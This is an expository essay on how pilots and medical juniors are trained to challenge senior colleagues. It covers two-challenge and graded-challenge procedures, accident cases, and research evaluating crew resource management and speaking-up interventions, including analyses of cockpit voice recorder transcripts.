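The two-challenge rule began as a way to detect an incapacitated pilot. Incapacitation can be hard to notice, because a pilot who has had a minor stroke may sit upright with his eyes open and do nothing. His colleague can't diagnose him during an approach, so the procedure relies on whether he responds. The monitoring pilot calls out a significant deviation. If the pilot flying neither answers nor corrects it, the monitoring pilot repeats the call at once. If there is still no response, the monitoring pilot takes control and makes the aircraft safe before working out what is wrong.

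This spares the first officer from having to judge the captain's competence or win an argument. But the rule doesn't fully solve the problem of deference, because a conscious captain can answer and carry on. The KLM captain at Tenerife replied "Oh, yes" to his flight engineer, which would have satisfied the rule. Graded methods cover this case by making the next step depend on whether the aircraft is safe, not just on whether the captain has replied.

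A pilot taking over the controls says "I have control" and the other confirms with "You have control"; American crews often say "my aircraft" instead. The exchange is meant to stop the two pilots from moving the controls in different directions, which can be as dangerous as the original error. *Error Management Training* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2004) reports interviews with 14 experienced Australian instructors and check captains, one of whom described the usual steps before a takeover. The pilot first says "you're too high and you're too fast", then repeats it with an instruction to reduce speed, and if nothing happens says "I have control". This instructor was describing a captain correcting a first officer, who is unlikely to dispute it, and a first officer would find the same words harder to say to a captain.

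The CAA quotes a first officer whose captain added power after levelling off but forgot to retract the speed brake, the panels on the wing that slow the aircraft. The first officer called it twice, as his airline's procedure required, and got no response. When he reached across to retract it himself, as the procedure then required, the captain slapped his hand away, told him off and retracted it. Afterwards the two exchanged only standard calls. The procedure had worked because the speed brake was stowed, but the first officer thought the atmosphere would have been dangerous in an emergency.

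Airlines set procedures for when the monitoring pilot may intervene rather than only speak up. The clearest grounds are that the pilot flying doesn't respond or isn't correcting an immediate danger. *My Aircraft!*, a safety page from the insurer Global Aerospace, advises an immediate change of control if the pilot flying is too startled to react. It also mentions that the FAA urged airlines in 2015 to define the duties of the pilot flying and pilot monitoring because these were often unclear.

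A vague worry is much harder to act on. OPSGROUP's *How many pilots can stick their hand up and say they’ve taken*, an article on taking control from another pilot, describes cases in which no one has broken a procedure but something feels wrong, perhaps the other pilot's attitude. A pilot who can't identify the problem can't easily say what should change. The pilot can still raise the worry by saying "I am uncomfortable", but it hardly justifies seizing the controls.

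### Callouts, go-around rules and the time available

Airlines can also settle some disputes before the flight. They require the monitoring pilot to call "speed" or "sink rate" whenever that value is outside its limit, whoever is flying. They also require the crew to go around if the approach isn't stable by a set height, commonly 1,000 feet above the runway in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. A stable aircraft is on the correct path at the correct speed, with its wheels and flaps set for landing, and needs only small corrections. A first officer who calls "unstable, go around" is applying an airline rule that the captain has agreed to follow, rather than judging the captain's skill.

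Such rules are particularly useful because crews have so little time during an approach. Suppose a captain is too fast and above the approach path at 1,000 feet, and must go around if the approach is still unstable at 500 feet. At a normal descent rate of 700 feet a minute, the aircraft takes about 43 seconds to descend those 500 feet. If each of the four steps in a graded challenge takes ten seconds, including the time to see whether the aircraft responds, the crew member finishes with about three seconds left.

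But an aircraft that is too high often descends faster to get back to the correct path. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would descend the same 500 feet in 20 seconds, enough time for two steps. All four steps would take 40 seconds, in which the aircraft would descend 1,000 feet and reach the ground. These figures assume that each step takes ten seconds, but two short callouts may take less, and a captain absorbed in flying may take longer to react to one.

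Crews therefore learn to start at whichever step suits the time left. At 5,000 feet, a first officer has time to start by asking about the plan. At 1,000 feet and descending at 1,500 feet a minute, the first officer should start with "unstable, go around", and may next need to say "I have control". The CAA also says that when the danger is urgent, what a pilot says matters far more than how politely they say it, and that a working relationship can usually survive a blunt remark about a threat both pilots share.

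In the 2009 Lubbock crash, the first officer had rules to support a challenge to the captain but did not use them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain recognised a flap fault at about 1,400 feet above the ground. The fault called for a go-around, but he started troubleshooting while the first officer kept flying, and neither adequately watched the airspeed. The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, went off several times, which was another reason to go around.

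The first officer was still the pilot flying when she asked about going around. Her question left the decision to the captain, although the procedures already required a go-around. He took over at 700 feet. At 500 feet, with the aircraft descending at 2,050 feet a minute, an automatic pull-up warning sounded. At that rate the crew had less than 15 seconds left, and a single ten-second challenge would have taken more than two-thirds of that time. The NTSB thought the captain could probably still have avoided the crash by going around immediately.

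If a stated rule had required a go-around after a flap failure, the first officer could have announced "Flap failure, going around" instead of asking a question. That might not have been enough with a captain who was ignoring the stick shaker and the ground warning, but he would have had to overrule a standard procedure to stop her.

### What captains learn to do

A captain can make many challenges unnecessary by explaining the plan. The CAA gives the example of a pilot who suddenly turns to shorten the arrival. The monitoring pilot worries that the aircraft now has too little distance to slow down and will come too close to the traffic ahead. The pilot flying has already thought of both problems and intends to lengthen a later leg, but hasn't said so. Deciding whether to object distracts the monitoring pilot from monitoring. One sentence about the plan would have prevented this and made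 any real departure from the plan easier to spot.

Captains also learn to ask open questions. "That's enough fuel, isn't it?" encourages the first officer to agree, while "What fuel figure would you be comfortable with?" makes them think independently. Voicing a doubt can work just as well. A captain quoted by the CAA was taxiing out in very bad weather. The cockpit had gone quiet, and the aircraft ahead kept taking off. When he said he was thinking of returning to the gate, the first officer agreed instantly, with obvious relief. After they announced their decision on the radio, the crews behind them asked to return too. Each crew had apparently taken the others' silence as a sign that conditions were acceptable.

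A captain's response to a challenge affects whether the first officer will make another. The CAA advises captains to acknowledge an objection even when they disagree with it, and to show some appreciation after the flight if there was no time during it.

The captain need not put every decision to a vote. The CAA thinks some crews took CRM too far and ended up with nobody clearly in charge. It describes a first officer who was landing in gusty crosswinds at the limit. Both pilots wished the captain were flying, but neither said so, and the heavy landing damaged the aircraft. The captain may have thought that taking over would be bad CRM. In another case, an examiner asked a captain why he hadn't consulted his first officer before diverting. The captain explained that the first officer was already overloaded and making mistakes, that fuel was short and that the choice was obvious. He had checked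 that the first officer was comfortable with the airport he chose.

Courses may still do less for captains than for first officers. Perkins and others, cited by Pollitt and colleagues, concluded that CRM gives captains too few practical tools for making it safe for crew to speak up. In 1979, the NTSB had put the captains' half of the training first.

### Practising the words

Knowing the steps is not much use if a pilot has never said them aloud. In the classroom, trainers can read out a short scenario and ask each pilot for the exact words they would use. The CAA suggests turning these scenarios into five-minute exercises in a simulator, even a basic one on a personal computer. The trainer sets up a descent that is too slow to meet a height restriction, varies the urgency and leaves the first officer to intervene. Afterwards, the captain describes what it was like to be challenged. First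 officers rarely hear this on normal flights, where they have to guess the captain's reaction from his or her face.

In longer exercises, a crew flies a complete trip in a full-flight simulator and deals with problems as they arise. Crews may not need such an expensive simulator to learn to communicate. Pollitt and colleagues cite research suggesting that well-designed simpler simulations can be as good or better for practising coordination. They also favour unpredictable scenarios, since crews who know what is coming mainly learn to follow the procedure.

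Some instructors make mistakes on purpose. One of Thomas and Petrilli's interviewees tells trainees beforehand that he will do a few unusual things to check that they are watching. Another says he doesn't need to make deliberate mistakes because he makes enough by accident. Warning trainees is fair to them, but it makes the exercise easier because they expect planted errors and have permission to point them out. On an ordinary flight, a first officer must first decide that the captain really is wrong.

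The debriefing should follow as soon as possible. Instructors would skip trivial slips and discuss errors that the trainee missed, that threatened safety or that revealed a gap in knowledge. Thomas and Petrilli suggest going through an error in chronological order: its causes, how the crew tried to avoid it, how they detected it, its consequences and how they resolved it. When a first officer has failed to challenge the captain, this would help instructors tell whether the officer missed the problem or noticed it and kept quiet.

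Role play is limited because the captain in the simulator is acting and the first officer knows that nobody will die. The CAA accepts that the social pressures won't be realistic, and adds that a simulator can also make pilots less willing to speak up. Some keep their doubts to themselves because the trainer is watching and the doubt might turn out to be silly. A pilot who says the right sentence in an exercise has shown that he knows it, but not that he would use it with a captain who has 14,000 flying hours.

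The NTSB nevertheless considered practice essential after the Lubbock accident. The first officer's CRM training had included no role play, and the board argued that lectures can't provide the targeted practice and feedback that pilots need to become assertive. In 2011 it asked the FAA to require role-playing or simulator exercises that teach first officers to voice concerns assertively and captains to lead in a way that supports this.

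In 1996 a Continental Airlines DC-9 crashed at Houston after the captain rejected the first officer's request to go around and the first officer did not press it. The NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines promise pilots that they would face no reprisals for appropriate questioning, and to have pilots practise stating concerns clearly. The FAA included the advice on reprisals in an advisory circular, which airlines do not have to follow. It did not issue the bulletin to its inspectors that the NTSB expected, so the NTSB closed the matter as "unacceptable".

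The FAA came closest to doing what the NTSB asked after the Lubbock crash when it issued a rule on pilot professional development in 2020. The rule requires US airlines to train captains in leadership, command and mentoring, which covers part of the NTSB's request concerning captains. It came from a law Congress passed after a different crash, near Buffalo in February 2009.

### What regulators require, and the complaint about box-ticking

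In the United States, airlines, commuter and charter operators and companies that manage shared aircraft must all train their pilots in CRM. European law requires it for pilots and cabin crew, and a 2015 revision added resilience and how to handle startle and surprise to the syllabus. The UK kept the European framework when it left the EU. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) guidance handbook also covers the newer practice of assessing technical and social skills together as a single set of competencies. Examiners look for specific behaviours, such as checking that a colleague is ready to listen before telling them something. The CAA cautions that hardly anyone has tested whether these behaviours are valid measures of pilot performance.

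Regulators tend to specify topics and leave the content to airlines. Pollitt and colleagues describe the official guidance as a long list of headings with little about what to teach under each. An airline can choose PACE, CUS or its own method, and can rehearse it in a simulator or just mention it on a slide. Small operators often hire outside trainers, whom the regulator does not oversee directly.

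In their review, Pollitt and colleagues report complaints that CRM has in many places become a "checkbox" exercise, run mainly to comply with the law. Trainers lecture from recycled presentations, or pilots click through an online course alone. Subject experts, usually pilots, often write the material without help from anyone trained in psychology or teaching, and each notable accident adds another topic to an already crowded syllabus. Some of the reviewers train and examine pilots, so they know such courses at first hand, but they did not search the literature systematically and do not say how many airlines teach this way.

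If the complaint is accurate, challenge training suffers more than most of the syllabus. A pilot can learn about fatigue from a screen but needs another person to practise interrupting a captain. An online module entirely about flying may still give a first officer less practice at disagreeing with someone than "Lost on the Moon" did.

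## Does the training change what people do?

A first officer can enjoy a CRM course, pass a test on graded challenges and still say nothing when the captain flies a bad approach. Researchers usually separate these outcomes using a four-level scale devised by Donald Kirkpatrick, a specialist in workplace training. The first level, reactions, covers whether trainees liked the course or thought it useful. The second, learning, covers what they know afterwards and whether their attitudes have shifted, for example on whether a junior should question a captain in an emergency. The third, behaviour, covers whether they use the training at work or in a realistic simulation. The fourth, organisational results, covers the benefits the airline hopes for, chiefly fewer accidents.

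Each level is harder to measure than the one before, and more worth knowing about. A trainer can collect reactions on a form at the end of the day. *A communication training program to encourage speaking-up behavior in surgical oncology* (D'Agostino, Bialer and Walters, 2017) describes a course that participants rated highly, but people can like a course and still behave as they did before. To measure behaviour, someone has to watch the trainees when a senior colleague is making a mistake.

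### What the reviews found

In 2001 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and three colleagues reviewed the published evaluations of CRM and could not tell whether the training had made anyone safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), by Salas, Wilson and colleagues, reviewed 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses. The results for learning and behaviour were mixed, even within a single industry, and the effect on safety was still unknown.

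O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) were more positive in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*. Their meta-analysis, which averaged the effects found in 16 evaluations, showed large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium one on knowledge. Salas and Wilson also co-wrote this paper, and its findings conflict less with their review than they first appear to. A large average effect can include several studies that found none. A meta-analysis also has to leave out studies that don't publish enough figures to calculate an effect, and O'Connor and colleagues complained that there were many of these.

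*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies of CRM-style courses for acute care teams in hospitals.

| Outcome | O'Connor and colleagues: 16 studies, several industries | O'Dea and colleagues: 20 studies, acute hospital care |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 4 out of 5 | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Knowledge | Medium effect | Large effect (d = 1.05) |
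| Attitudes | Large effect | Small effect (d = 0.22) |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Large effect (d = 1.25) |
| Organisational results | Not analysed | Too little evidence on patient care |

d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.25 means the average trained person does better than about 89 per cent of untrained people. For a d of 0.22 the share is about 59 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50. Few studies measure every outcome, so each d is probably based on fewer studies than the total.

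The effect on attitudes in hospitals may be small because staff who already agree that juniors should speak up can't agree much more after a course. The large change in behaviour is more surprising, given that attitudes hardly moved. One explanation is that evaluators often watch trainees soon after the course, in an exercise where everyone knows what the instructor hopes to see. A trainee can use the right phrase there without having changed her attitude.

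Neither meta-analysis has a separate category for challenge. "Behaviour" can include briefings, sharing out the work and reading back instructions, as well as objecting to a superior's decision. A crew's score could therefore improve a lot even if its first officer still hinted at concerns instead of stating them directly. The closest aviation studies are some small evaluations of US Navy courses from the 1990s. One tested five hours of instruction on communication and assertiveness, and another tested a course with modules on both. All five Navy studies that examined behaviour found more CRM behaviour straight after the training. But the early Navy studies had about 49 participants on average, most of them helicopter crew.

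### The US Navy's evaluation

The Navy's programme is unusual in naming assertiveness as a separate skill, alongside communication, leadership, decision-making, situation awareness, mission analysis and adaptability. Every naval aviator has classroom training in these seven skills each year, and an instructor assesses each aviator's CRM in a real or simulated flight. The programme was long established by the 2000s. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) examined it at three of Kirkpatrick's levels in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*.

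O'Connor and colleagues measured reactions with one question from a safety survey that squadrons complete regularly. Of 51,570 responses between 2000 and 2008, about 83 per cent agreed that the squadron's CRM programme was improving performance and safety. That was slightly below the rate for the survey as a whole, in which 85.3 per cent of answers were as favourable. Crews of fighters and similar aircraft were less enthusiastic than others in the early 2000s but had mostly caught up after 2003, a change that O'Connor and colleagues attribute to a version of the course tailored to those crews.

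As a measure of learning, 172 aviators took a short multiple-choice test without preparing and averaged 73 per cent. More than 500 completed an attitude questionnaire with statements such as "junior aviators should not question the aircraft commander in emergencies". Their answers favoured direct communication and assertiveness with superiors, and junior and senior officers did not differ significantly. In an earlier survey of 272 Navy divers, juniors were more willing to speak up than seniors. If juniors already believe in speaking up, a course that tries to persuade them of its importance can add little. Questionnaire answers may also fail to predict how people word a correction, as Fischer and Orasanu's European results suggested.

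The syllabus covers assertiveness separately, but O'Connor and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. They also didn't observe behaviour, and they acknowledge that aviators might know the concepts well but not use them in the aircraft.

Between the fiscal years 1997 and 2007, the Navy's helicopters, fighters and other tactical aircraft had 238 mishaps in the most serious category, those that destroyed an aircraft, killed or permanently disabled someone, or cost more than a million dollars. At least one CRM failure contributed to 68.9 per cent of them. To test whether the mishap rate had varied from year to year by more than chance, the researchers simulated the eleven years 10,000 times, assuming a constant rate. The real figures varied no more than expected. The researchers also detected no change in the rate of mishaps involving CRM failures.

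This is weaker evidence against the training than it may sound. The Navy introduced CRM in the late 1980s, and the basic instruction changed little during the years in the study. If the training prevented a fifth of mishaps every year, the rate would be lower than without it, but still flat. The result counts against the programme having improved over those years, but doesn't show whether the Navy would have lost more aircraft without it.

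Comparison with earlier periods is weak evidence of whether the training changes behaviour. The share of major naval mishaps that investigators attributed to CRM failures rose from 45 per cent in the late 1980s to 56 per cent in 1990 to 1996, and later to 68.9 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that crews got worse, because the share also rises if engines become more reliable and crews stay the same. Investigators who have taken CRM courses may also be quicker to recognise a CRM failure.

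### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which CRM spread, but it is hard to tell how much the training contributed because airlines made many other changes in the same period. They replaced older jets with more reliable ones, introduced firmer rules on callouts and unstable approaches, and fitted ground-proximity warnings, which sound when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Some of these changes would hide a failure of CRM. If a first officer notices a hill and keeps quiet, a ground-proximity alarm may still save the aircraft, and the flight would count as a success in the accident statistics.

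Accidents are also too rare to show much about one airline's course. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year and averages one fatal accident per five million flights. It should expect two fatal accidents in a decade, or one if a new course halved the risk. But even if the risk had not changed, the airline would have one or none in about 41 per cent of decades by chance. Pooling many airlines gives more accidents to count, but their courses, aircraft and routes also differ.

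O'Connor and colleagues would have liked a control group of Navy squadrons without CRM training, but they doubted that senior officers would agree, and thought withholding the training would be unethical given the existing evidence in its favour. If the Navy had introduced it in some squadrons a few years before others, comparing them might have been informative, but that comparison is no longer possible once everyone has been trained.

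The effect of CRM training is also hard to isolate at sea. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) mentions a shipping company that improved on several metrics between 1992, when it began CRM training, and 1996. In those years the company also introduced three other safety measures, and accidents were falling throughout the industry.

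Havinga and colleagues searched for studies of CRM in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. To count as evidence, an evaluation had to compare trained people with a control group or with themselves before the course. It also had to report basic statistics, describe its measurements and analyse them in a way that matched what they were supposed to measure. Of the six evaluations that met these criteria, two found an improvement, one had mixed results and three found no effect.

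Those six evaluations came from only three studies, because a single study could evaluate several outcomes. One found better attitudes among nuclear power staff. In another, reactor operators who had taken CRM worked better as a team in a simulator than a control group, but their situation awareness and workload were no different. But the trained operators were more experienced, and the people rating them had designed and taught the course. In the third, offshore oil workers changed their attitudes to decision-making and their own limitations, but not to communication, and they gained no knowledge. The researchers wondered whether the workers had lost interest in the last test because they were about to go home.

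Havinga and colleagues conclude that these results challenge the assumption of a clear link between CRM and safety in the four industries. They also expect published studies to make CRM look more effective than it is, since companies are more likely to evaluate their better courses and journals are more likely to publish positive results. However, there are only three studies, and none reports a separate result for challenging a superior. They give reason to doubt CRM courses in general, but provide very little evidence about whether someone can learn to tell a captain to go around.

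### Teaching juniors to challenge: the hospital simulations

Hospital researchers have tested more directly whether people challenge a senior colleague. In a simulated operation, a senior doctor who is in on the experiment can make the same mistake in front of every participant, and the researchers can record who objects and how. Because they planted the error, they know there was something to object to, which they couldn't know from accident statistics or questionnaires.

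Some of this work uses methods from aviation. In *The Two Challenge Rule*, the anaesthetist Oren Guttman traces the rule to a US Army aviation manual and describes a hospital version meant to let anyone in the team call a hard stop. In a study published in 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to anaesthesia residents, doctors who are training in the specialty. Their version combined advocacy, stating the concern, with inquiry, asking for the other person's reasoning. According to *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer staff that discusses the experiment, the residents challenged other physicians more often and more effectively in simulated operations after the teaching.

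This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing whether training gets junior crew to challenge captains. The residents learned a specific technique and then used it on people with more authority. But they used it in a simulation, and they had an unusually good reason to try the phrase because they had just learned it.

Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested a speaking-up workshop on fully trained, practising anaesthetists attending a compulsory crisis-management course in Boston between 2008 and 2011. They randomly assigned participants to have the workshop or not, then put them in simulations where the problem came from a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop did not improve their speaking up.

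The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because they differed in both the people trained and what they were taught. Residents expect to be taught how to behave, whereas a specialist with fifteen years in operating theatres has settled habits and may feel there is nothing to learn from a workshop. The content may also have mattered, since a two-step rule is easier to recall under pressure than general encouragement. The discouraging result may be more relevant to airlines, because most first officers who attend a yearly CRM session are fully qualified and have heard the material before.

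In doctoral research at ETH Zurich, Weiss (2014) found that an intervention to increase speaking up changed how nurses behaved but not how residents did. Nurses and doctors differ in profession and rank, so the same course may meet different obstacles in each group. Bienefeld and Grote found that reasons for silence also varied by group among airline crews, which makes it doubtful that a single module would suit pilots and cabin crew equally.

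The wider literature tends to support training, though often with weaker evidence. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, found two studies in which interns or residents spoke up more after an intervention. Three other studies found that more participants felt able to speak up. Feeling able to speak up is closer to an attitude than a behaviour, and a junior may lose that feeling in front of a real surgeon.

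How researchers define a challenge also affects what they find. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, obstetricians at one hospital took part in 13 simulations with 26 other doctors, midwives and nurses. Each obstetrician had secretly agreed to commit five errors of judgement or lapses of professionalism. The less senior staff mostly challenged them indirectly. A researcher who counted only blunt objections would have recorded many of these challenges as silence, although some may have been clear to the obstetrician.

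The cancer staff in *Trade-offs between voice and silence* were tactful partly because they found it exceptionally hard to correct a colleague in front of a patient or relatives, and worried about the patient's trust in that colleague. They often used questions, gestures and looks instead, which did not always work. Pilots have one fewer reason to hint, since passengers can't watch them behind a closed cockpit door, so a method that fails at the bedside might still work in an aircraft.

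### Changing the senior's behaviour instead

All these courses rely on the person with less power to speak up. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, which draws on the same kind of simulation with obstetricians, criticises researchers for focusing on making juniors braver and neglecting how their leaders keep them quiet. Several experiments have therefore changed the senior's behaviour instead of training the junior.

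In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues used a simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn and then cut tissue, two basic steps of keyhole surgery. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to be encouraged by the surgeon and 27 to be discouraged. The encouraged students were more likely to speak up when they witnessed a surgical mistake.

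These students had not been given a course in assertiveness. They knew the correct order of the steps, and the surgeon's manner alone changed how many of them mentioned it. However, the trial compared an encouraging surgeon with a discouraging one and included no ordinary surgeon, so encouragement may have helped, discouragement may have done harm, or both. The difference matters to an airline, because stopping a few captains from silencing their crews requires a different remedy from getting most captains to be warmer.

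The senior's choice of words may also matter. Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018) report in *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior* that inclusive language from leaders promotes speaking up in teams drawn from several professions. In her earlier thesis, Weiss found that a leader who said "we" raised residents' intentions to speak up. Intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but captains can easily say "we", and they don't need a simulator to do it.

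In *Leadership and member voice in action teams* (2018), Farh and Chen used observations and surveys from 105 surgical team episodes. Team members spoke up more when the leader gave direction, both while preparing and while operating, and when the leader coached them. Supportive behaviour wasn't linked to more speaking up at either stage, and during preparation it was linked to less in teams whose members knew each other well. Farh and Chen did not assign leaders to behave in a certain way, so other differences between the teams may explain the pattern. But it fits the CAA's advice that captains should explain their plans.

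### Walking the plank

In studies set in operating theatres and cockpits, a participant who says nothing may not have noticed the problem. The psychologists Mark Noort, Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie designed a laboratory task called "Walking the Plank" around a danger that anyone can understand, and asked participants afterwards whether they had been worried. The task grew out of a doctoral project that included twelve experiments with 1,222 people in all (Noort, 2020, *The behavioural nature of safety voice*).

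Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *The sounds of safety silence*, describe a version with 404 participants, nearly all of them students, who thought the study was about creativity. A research assistant asked each participant to help test some ideas for using a plank that could supposedly hold only 30 kilograms. One idea was to use it as a footbridge, so the participant laid it across two chairs, and the assistant announced that she or he would now walk over it.

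Of the 392 people in the analysis, 309 said they had been concerned, and half of those (155) said something before the assistant finished crossing. The other half stayed silent, even though they had no career at stake, would probably never see the assistant again and knew that almost any adult weighs more than 30 kilograms. Some of the silence in cockpits may therefore not need an explanation specific to aviation. Of the 83 people who said they had not been concerned, 32 also spoke up. They may have been concerned at the time, but they filled in the questionnaire after the plank had held, when it was easy to remember having been calm.

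Noort and colleagues randomly varied three things beforehand, two of which were exercises. Some participants looked for hazards in a photograph of a man crossing a busy road while on the phone, and some recalled an occasion when they had been responsible for an outcome. Neither exercise directly increased speaking up among participants who were concerned, and recalling responsibility did not even make participants feel more responsible.

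The assistant's remarks affected what concerned participants said. The assistant told some participants they were welcome to share their thoughts and that doing so would not affect their payment. Others heard that the assistant disliked people sharing opinions and might cut their reward. Among concerned participants, those who were encouraged used about four more words from a list associated with raising safety concerns than those who were discouraged. The average score on that list was around 17, with a standard deviation of about 15, so the difference was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

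Even that may overstate the effect. The list contains everyday words such as "just", "so" and "you", and participants' scores correlated at 0.95 with the total number of words they said. People told to share their thoughts will naturally talk more, whether or not they give a warning. A better sign comes from the earliest stage, when the assistant first proposed the footbridge. The odds that a concerned participant said nothing then were about a fifth as high with encouragement as without it.

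Of the 187 people who raised a concern, 104 did so only when the danger was imminent, and by then they spoke more hesitantly and hinted more. In an aircraft, this would be like speaking up at 500 feet instead of 5,000. A captain who invites comments in the briefing may benefit more from hearing the same objections sooner than from hearing additional ones.

### Which has the larger effect?

None of these experiments both trained juniors and changed how seniors behaved, so the two approaches can only be compared indirectly. On this evidence, the senior's behaviour looks like the more dependable influence. Medical students and plank-builders with no training in challenging seniors spoke up differently depending on how the senior treated them, while specialists who attended a workshop on speaking up did no better than those who had not. Teaching did work for Pian-Smith and colleagues' residents,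 who learned a specific technique.

The comparison is not quite fair to the teaching, though, because a workshop has to overcome a person's old habits, while the surgeon and the research assistant were following a script. The results show that juniors respond when a senior invites objections, but not that a course can teach a real captain to invite them, keep doing so at the end of a long duty day and react well when a first officer objects. A trial of that would assign captains to leadership training at random, then plant an error and see whether their untrained first officers spoke up.

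### How long it lasts

Most evaluators measure the effects of a course soon after it ends. In all six evaluations that Havinga and colleagues accepted, the measurements came right after the training. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to support any long-term effect in hospitals.

The few studies with longer follow-up give some reason to worry that the change in attitudes fades. C. M. Irwin found in 1991 that airline pilots' attitudes to CRM became less favourable over time. Helmreich and colleagues reported in 1999 that acceptance of the basic ideas slipped even among pilots who had refresher training. One group of mariners changed their attitudes after a course and moved part of the way back over the next six months, although Havinga and colleagues point out that nobody tested whether that shift was more than random variation. The Navy survey found no decline in approval of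 the programme over eight years, but it measured only approval, and Navy aviators had new training every year.

These findings concern attitudes and reactions. Pilots' ability to use a graded challenge may fade faster or more slowly. They may remember a fixed phrase long after they lose enthusiasm for the course. But a first officer may fly for years with reasonable captains and never need the third step of PACE, so she gets no practice at the part that matters most. Annual refreshers are a sensible precaution if they include saying the words aloud, but none of these studies shows that a year is the right interval.

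Airlines could test fairly cheaply how long the training lasts. Noort and colleagues suggest that leaders make deliberate, controlled mistakes, such as a lapse in hand hygiene on a ward, and record whether and how soon anyone speaks up. An airline could plant a similar error at the start of a recurrent simulator session, before the refresher and without the warning that some instructors give. Comparing crews six, twelve and twenty-four months after their last course would show how much of the training's effect remained.

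## Do crews speak up before real accidents, and are they heard?

Researchers staged the danger in the hospital simulations and the plank experiment. Cockpit voice recorders capture what crews say when the danger is real, and investigators have published transcripts of many of the recordings. Noort, Reader and Gillespie, who designed the plank task, also studied these transcripts. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), they report that flight crews spoke up about a danger in all but two of 172 accidents. They call this safety voice, which means raising a perceived hazard with someone of equal or higher rank, and they call the hearer's response safety listening.

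### How the researchers coded the transcripts

Noort and colleagues found 372 transcripts in three online databases and removed duplicates, files they could not retrieve and any not in English. This left transcripts from 172 accidents, which happened between 1962 and 2018 to airlines from 42 countries. The accidents killed 11,001 people, by a rough estimate 15 per cent of all deaths in commercial and corporate flying over those years. The researchers divided the talk into turns, each consisting of everything one person says before someone else speaks. Captains, first officers and flight engineers took 14,128 turns, and the juniors took slightly more than half of them.

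Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker mentioned a possible danger or sounded concerned. Reading out a checklist did not count. The assistants then scored the response in the next three turns. In each of these examples, a first officer is speaking to a captain.

| Score | Response | Flight | Warning | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Rejected | Surinam 764 | "according to that runway you look like you're high" | "Now it's okay." |
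| 0 | Ignored | Air Canada 621 | "you are low on the glide path" | "Okay" |
| 1 | Accepted in words | Tower Air 41 | "I don't guess you'll be able to get much of a run-up." | "No. Just do the best we can." |
| 2 | Acted on at once | United 173 | "We can't make anything" | "Okay, declare a mayday" |

The scoring takes some judgement. The Air Canada captain said "Okay", but only after the first officer had moved on to another remark, and the coders decided that the captain had not responded to the warning.

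### Nearly every crew mentions a danger

The two flights without any safety voice were TAM 3054 and Air India 182. A bomb destroyed Air India 182, so its crew may have had nothing to warn each other about. In the average transcript, 14 per cent of the crew's turns contained a warning, but the share ranged from 1 per cent on Asiana 214 to 67 per cent on PSA 182.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the silence theory, in which the aircraft crashes because nobody in the cockpit mentions the problem. It is much weaker evidence about whether juniors challenge captains. The count includes captains' own remarks, so an accident can count as "spoke up" because the captain commented on the weather. One remark is also a low threshold, since the average transcript has about 82 turns by these crew members.

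Noort and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people raised about 44 per cent of their concerns, but their own figure is the share of accidents in which someone spoke up. A crew with eight separate concerns during a flight and a 44 per cent chance of raising each one would raise at least one 99 per cent of the time. Crews could therefore speak up in almost every accident and still keep more than half of their concerns to themselves. The result is also consistent with Bienefeld and Grote's survey, in which crew members remembered staying silent on half the occasions when they could have spoken up.

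The sample also leaves out every flight on which a warning worked. For example, crews might mention the danger in 17,000 emergencies, 1 per cent of which end in a crash, and say nothing in four others, two of which end in a crash. The accident files would then hold 170 crashes with a warning and two without, which is the split that Noort and colleagues found, even though the flights without a warning were fifty times as likely to crash. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) recognise the problem in *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data*, a companion paper that describes the dataset. They suggest adding recordings of routine flights to find out how communication prevents accidents, but airlines guard those recordings closely.

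Coders marked each turn as either safety voice or not, so a hint counts the same as a demand. The Tenerife flight engineer's "Is he not clear, then?" would count, but the fifteen seconds in which he did not press the point would not be recorded. A late warning also counts the same as an early one. Just before US Air Force flight 27 hit birds, the co-pilot said "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but they had no time to act, and 24 people died. On SAS 751, the first officer spoke up repeatedly about the engines and the crew understood him, but the engines had taken in ice and nobody could fix them in the air.

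To check the coding, Noort and colleagues compared coders' marks on two randomly chosen transcripts with 291 turns, about 2 per cent of the number in the main analysis. Agreement was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If 14 per cent of those turns contained warnings, as in the average transcript, the coders disagreed about nearly three turns in ten. Such disagreement hardly affects the finding that almost every crew said something, because a crew needs only one clear warning to count. But it makes the finer comparisons less certain, and the paper gives no agreement figure for the coding of responses.

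### Were the warnings heard?

The average response scored 0.89, just below verbal acceptance. All the responses were favourable in 82 accidents, three accidents had a single bad response, and 33 accidents had repeated bad responses, with up to 33 bad responses on one flight. Noort and colleagues write that concerns were "often ignored or rejected", which is true of those 33 accidents but not of the typical one.

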